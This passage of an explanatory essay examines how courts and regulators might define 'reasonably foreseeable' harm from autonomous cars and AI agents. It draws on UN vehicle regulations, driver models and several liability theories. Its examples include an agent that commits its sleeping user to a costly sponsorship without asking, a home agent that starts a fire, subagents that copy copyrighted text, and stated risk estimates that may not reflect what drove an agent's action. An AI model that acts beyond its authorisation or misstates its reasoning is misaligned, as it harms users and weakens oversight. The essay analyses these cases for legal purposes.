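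These thresholds only illustrate the method, but they show that its meaning of "foreseeable" can be far from the ordinary one. An event that happens once in ten hours of driving would surprise nobody. A limit of once in a hundred hours is stricter, but 1,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would together encounter about 100 such events daily, so a manufacturer can be certain that they will happen. The stricter limit also requires guesswork, because 63 hours of recordings are too few to show directly which events are that rare.

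A range with the right total probability can also leave out something obvious. For cars that approach a slower vehicle, de Gelder and Op den Camp give one possible range in which the slower vehicle travels at 13% of the car's speed or more, even with the stricter limit. This range excludes stationary vehicles, yet they report that this type of event, including stationary vehicles, accounts for more than a quarter of two-vehicle crashes in the United States. They note that many different ranges usually satisfy the formula. A range that included stationary vehicles would have to exclude something else.

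These ranges exclude rare events by design, however serious. A child following a ball into the road is rare per hour of driving, and the formula has no term for the severity of the harm or the burden of avoiding it, both of which the Hand formula includes. The ranges are more useful as a minimum for what counts as foreseeable. A manufacturer can hardly claim that nobody could have expected an event inside the range, but falling outside it is only weak evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

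### What the UN rules require

De Gelder and Op den Camp were trying to define an existing legal phrase. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It defines "preventable" by comparison with a simulated human driver but sets no number for "reasonably foreseeable".

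In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185, the part of the rules that covers the approval of new vehicles under a 1958 treaty, is not yet in force. Governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

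The new rules still require a car to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT. They also apply "foreseeable" to the manufacturer's preparations. According to *ADS*, an entry on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer must describe how it chose test scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the car will encounter. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafts relied more on safety management, a written safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

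Draft guidance leaves the choice of human driver open too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to treat the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would be preferred over the others. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). This flexibility makes sense while the methods are changing quickly. But it also lets a manufacturer pick the reference driver that its car most easily beats, so the strictness of the standard depends largely on how closely the authorities examine that choice.

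One proposed amendment would stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the rules, because some collisions are unavoidable, such as those with road users who appear suddenly (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*). But whether a child who follows a ball into the road counts as appearing suddenly depends on whether the driver should have reacted to the ball.

### A competent human driver

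Regulation 157 includes a simple model driver who can brake but not steer. This driver notices a vehicle cutting in once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h and a vehicle cuts in at 72 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. It shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver starts to brake, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres at full braking before the speeds match. The collision is preventable only if the gap is at least 21 metres when the model driver notices the other vehicle.

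Under the regulation, automated systems must avoid any collision they safely can, and they are expected to avoid some that the model driver could not.

Real drivers' reaction times vary, so De Gelder and Op den Camp give their simulated driver a random reaction time, with an average of 0.92 seconds, and run the same scene repeatedly. They count a collision as "preventable" unless the driver crashes in more than half of the runs. A limit of one run in ten would make far fewer collisions preventable, and the data don't determine which limit is right.

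Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a much more detailed model at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, a self-driving car company. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to avoid observations they neither expect nor want. The simulated driver repeats these steps:

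1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. It cannot detect growth below a certain threshold.
2. It imagines many paths that the other vehicle might take. It favours paths that follow the rules of the road, until the other vehicle breaks one.
3. It checks how badly its current plan would turn out on those paths, and adds up the "surprise" over time.
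4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans. It prefers to avoid crashes, keep its speed, stay in its lane and not brake or steer harshly.
5. It carries out the best plan it has found, with a delay of 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

In one simulation, the vehicle ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot, for a total of 1.4 seconds. Across 896 such simulations, its reaction time was shorter when the gap was shorter, with a minimum of about one second, and it braked harder when the danger was more urgent. Both patterns match earlier research on human drivers.

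The researchers also compared the model with people in a driving simulator, who faced an oncoming vehicle that veered into their lane. When the vehicle crossed at a steep angle, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. At a medium angle, most crashed. The model reproduced all three results. It was less accurate about when people steered, and was typically at least half a second late when the vehicle came only partly into the lane.

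Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit these two situations, then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a vehicle turned right into the driver's path at an intersection. They report that it closely reproduced what people did in both simulator studies. This is good evidence that the model describes how people react beyond the cases used to build it.

A model that matches how people drive does not necessarily describe how a reasonable driver should react. At the medium angle, the simulated driver crashed 82.3% of the time. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. The setting that best matches people makes this collision look almost unavoidable, but a car's computer need not share a human limit on planning. Schumann and colleagues list benchmarks for automated vehicles among the uses of such models. Four of the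 seven researchers work for Waymo, and regulators could use such benchmarks to judge its cars, so someone else should choose the settings for them.

Driver models also cover only part of the legal question. They measure whether a driver could have prevented a collision once the conflict had begun, but not whether the driver should have slowed down beforehand or whether the car's developer should have expected the situation. For many other agents, there is no obvious equivalent of a driver model. For example, no simulator study establishes how a competent person would do an hour of unsupervised work on somebody else's computer.

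### What the developer could have found out

Abungu gives the example of an agent that controls the devices in a home. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove, something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. A competent person would not have done this, but that does not establish whether the developer should have expected the agent to do it.

Abungu argues that courts should ask about categories of harm, and should accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (pursuing the wrong aims), malfunction or misuse. The evidence would then be what the developer knew about such failures and what testing would have revealed. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had ever seen the particular chain of decisions that led the agent to the stove, if the kind of injury was familiar.

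The argument for putting this burden on developers is based on what Abungu calls abstraction choices. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can understand and predict, and they deliberately give up direct control so that the agent can work alone. If the resulting unpredictability protected them from liability, they would benefit from a risk they had created.

The developer chose to connect this agent to a stove, and could have made it ask before turning on anything hot. A developer could reply that they had little choice about making the agent opaque, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable agent that people can fully understand. That may be true, but it only weakens the part of the argument that treats opacity as a choice.

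A more serious objection is that "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse" covers almost every way an agent could hurt someone. If all such injuries are foreseeable, foreseeability no longer distinguishes one case from another. Abungu accepts categories this broad only for deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. This limits liability, but at those later stages courts will again face the hard question of how precisely to describe the harm.

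Other scholars Abungu discusses agree on the general approach but not on where to apply it. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable when they could have foreseen the general risk, and he applies this test to the link between carelessness and injury. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law needs only targeted changes. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will decide such cases.

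Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, gives a different reason to focus on the developer. AI systems often behave unlike people, in unexpected ways, so people cannot rely on instinct to predict when these systems will do harm. The parties best able to foresee the harm, given time and resources, have the least incentive to try. Rane concludes that the foreseeability of an AI system's harms depends largely on how carefully its creators investigate the system.

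This is a problem for any standard that relies on ordinary human expectations. The resident knows what a careless guest might do in a kitchen, but that is little help in predicting what an agent will do if it mistakes a recipe on a screen for an instruction. It would be unfair to hold the resident responsible for not foreseeing this. But by the same reasoning, a jury might excuse the developer too because the agent's behaviour seems so strange, unless somebody explains what testing could have shown.

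Rane and Abungu disagree more about what responsibility should depend on than about who should bear it. Rane would ask whether each party behaved responsibly given its knowledge of the system's tendencies. If that meant only the knowledge a party actually had, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less. The standard therefore works only if failing to investigate counts as irresponsible, as Rane's emphasis on due diligence suggests it should. Abungu's categories avoid this problem because they do not depend on what a particular developer learned, but they also give less credit to a developer that tested thoroughly and still missed something.

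Both approaches need some way to decide how much testing is enough. Traffic ranges could help, because a developer would have little excuse for never simulating an event inside the range. No comparable record of ordinary events exists for agents that run homes or write software, so a court would probably have to rely on experts, reports of earlier incidents and other developers' tests.

### What the agent predicted

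Many agents make their own predictions. A self-driving car has to estimate where other vehicles will be in a few seconds, and a language-model agent can write down what might go wrong with its plan. Mukherjee and Chang propose using such predictions as a stand-in for foresight, which doesn't require deciding whether the agent really foresees anything. They compare their proposal with older legal devices that made one party responsible for another's actions, such as the rule that makes companies liable for what their employees do at work.

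The proposal is meant for cases with several parties and sometimes several agents. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents to collect material, and these copy large amounts of copyrighted text. The user never asked for this, and the developer can say that the system has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, mark each agent's goals and predictions, and use it to trace the copying back to human choices.

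This evidence comes from the event itself, unlike traffic data or a model driver. If the home agent's log showed that it had estimated a 10% chance of fire and turned on the stove anyway, a court would not need to guess whether anyone could have predicted the fire, because the developer's own product had done so.

A low prediction is much harder to interpret, because the fire may really have been unlikely or the agent may have been bad at predicting fires.

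Investigators can partly separate these explanations by checking the agent's earlier predictions against what happened. Suppose a developer's cars predicted a 1% chance of a near-collision on 10,000 occasions. About 100 near-collisions should have followed. If there were 400, the cars were underestimating the risk by a factor of four, and the developer had the records to discover this. The unreliable predictions are then evidence that the developer should have known not to trust them.

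Predictions can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in some situations. Suppose that 9,900 of those occasions were on motorways, where the true chance of a near-collision was 0.5%, and 100 involved a ball rolling into a residential street, where it was 50%. There would be about 100 near-collisions in total, so the predictions would look accurate, but they would be wrong by a factor of 50 in the situation that matters to the child's family. The check therefore has to use situations similar to the accident, and there may be few of them.

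Even the average is hard to check for deaths. If a car's software estimated the chance of a death at one in a million, the company would need about three million similar occasions without a death to be 95% confident that the true chance was no higher. Near-collisions are more common and can be counted instead, but only if the same faults cause both.

A car's software usually uses its predictions to choose an action, so an error in a prediction can explain the action. But a risk estimate that a language-model agent writes in a report may not have affected its choice, just as the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that decided its answer. Investigators could test this by replacing the estimate with a much higher one and rerunning the agent. If the agent still turned on the stove, the original estimate was not what led it to do so.

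Using predictions in court would also give developers an incentive to know as little as possible. They could train their agents to write lower estimates, or stop recording them. Mukherjee and Chang partly address this problem by also examining the system's safety design. A court could treat missing or poorly tested predictions as a fault in that design.

### Judging the design instead

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, doubts that foreseeability is an adequate standard for courts. A developer cannot predict which error a language model will make in response to a new request, and a user cannot predict which series of steps an agent will take. Yao accepts that failures are foreseeable as a class, and that this may be enough to establish a duty of care. But foreseeability of this kind does not determine how to divide the blame between the user and the developer when both could have foreseen that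 something might go wrong.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that judges the developer by four features of the agent's design. The agent should check its actions against the limits set for it, disclose how reliable its information is, confirm important steps with the user as it works, and keep a log that investigators can use.

An incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026 shows how this would work. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. It is hard to say whether anyone could have foreseen this particular deal, but much easier to establish from the log that Heyneman had authorised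 the agent to seek access and that it never asked him about the sponsorship.

The log also helps divide responsibility. Yao distinguishes cases where the agent departs from anything the user approved, cases where the user controls it step by step, and cases where the two plan together. If Heyneman had seen the sponsorship in a plan and accepted it, he would bear more of the responsibility. An incident can move from one category to another as the agent works.

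This standard is easier to apply than the others because a court can check whether a confirmation step existed. It also gives developers something specific to build. However, it suits only agents that have time to ask, and a car cannot consult its passenger two seconds before a collision. Frequent requests are also a problem, because a resident whose home agent asks about everything will soon approve requests without reading them.

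An agent can have all four features and still be dangerous. A car could habitually drive too fast past parked vehicles and keep perfect records of doing so. Someone also has to decide which steps are important enough to need confirmation. Sponsorships and stoves are easy choices now that there are examples, but for a new kind of agent, the developer must first anticipate which actions could cause serious harm. The design standard therefore still depends on foresight, but requires it earlier, when precautions are easier to take.

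### Court rulings and legislation

The court decisions that Abungu and Yao discuss do not settle whose foresight counts. Yao uses the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida against a chatbot company, to construct a scenario in which an AI companion drifts over many conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. When the court ruled on the company's motion to dismiss in May 2025, it had to decide only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. The ruling therefore does not establish that a reasonable developer would have anticipated the harm.

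Abungu cites the case as a sign that courts are increasingly open to treating AI systems as products. This could make the choice of reference actor less important in some lawsuits, because foreseeability has a different role in product liability than in negligence. Abungu expects injured people to keep bringing negligence claims as well.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court opinions invented by ChatGPT. The judge faulted the lawyers for submitting the fake opinions and for continuing to defend them after others questioned whether they existed. The outcome fits Rane's focus on what each party did with its knowledge, at least once the lawyers had reason to doubt the citations. But the case was about professional duties, and the court did not have to decide what ChatGPT's developer should have foreseen.

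A narrower California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying solely on the defense that the system acted autonomously. The developer of the home agent could not escape liability in California just by showing that the agent turned on the stove autonomously. The developer could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this, and the court would then have to decide how much testing a reasonable developer would have done.
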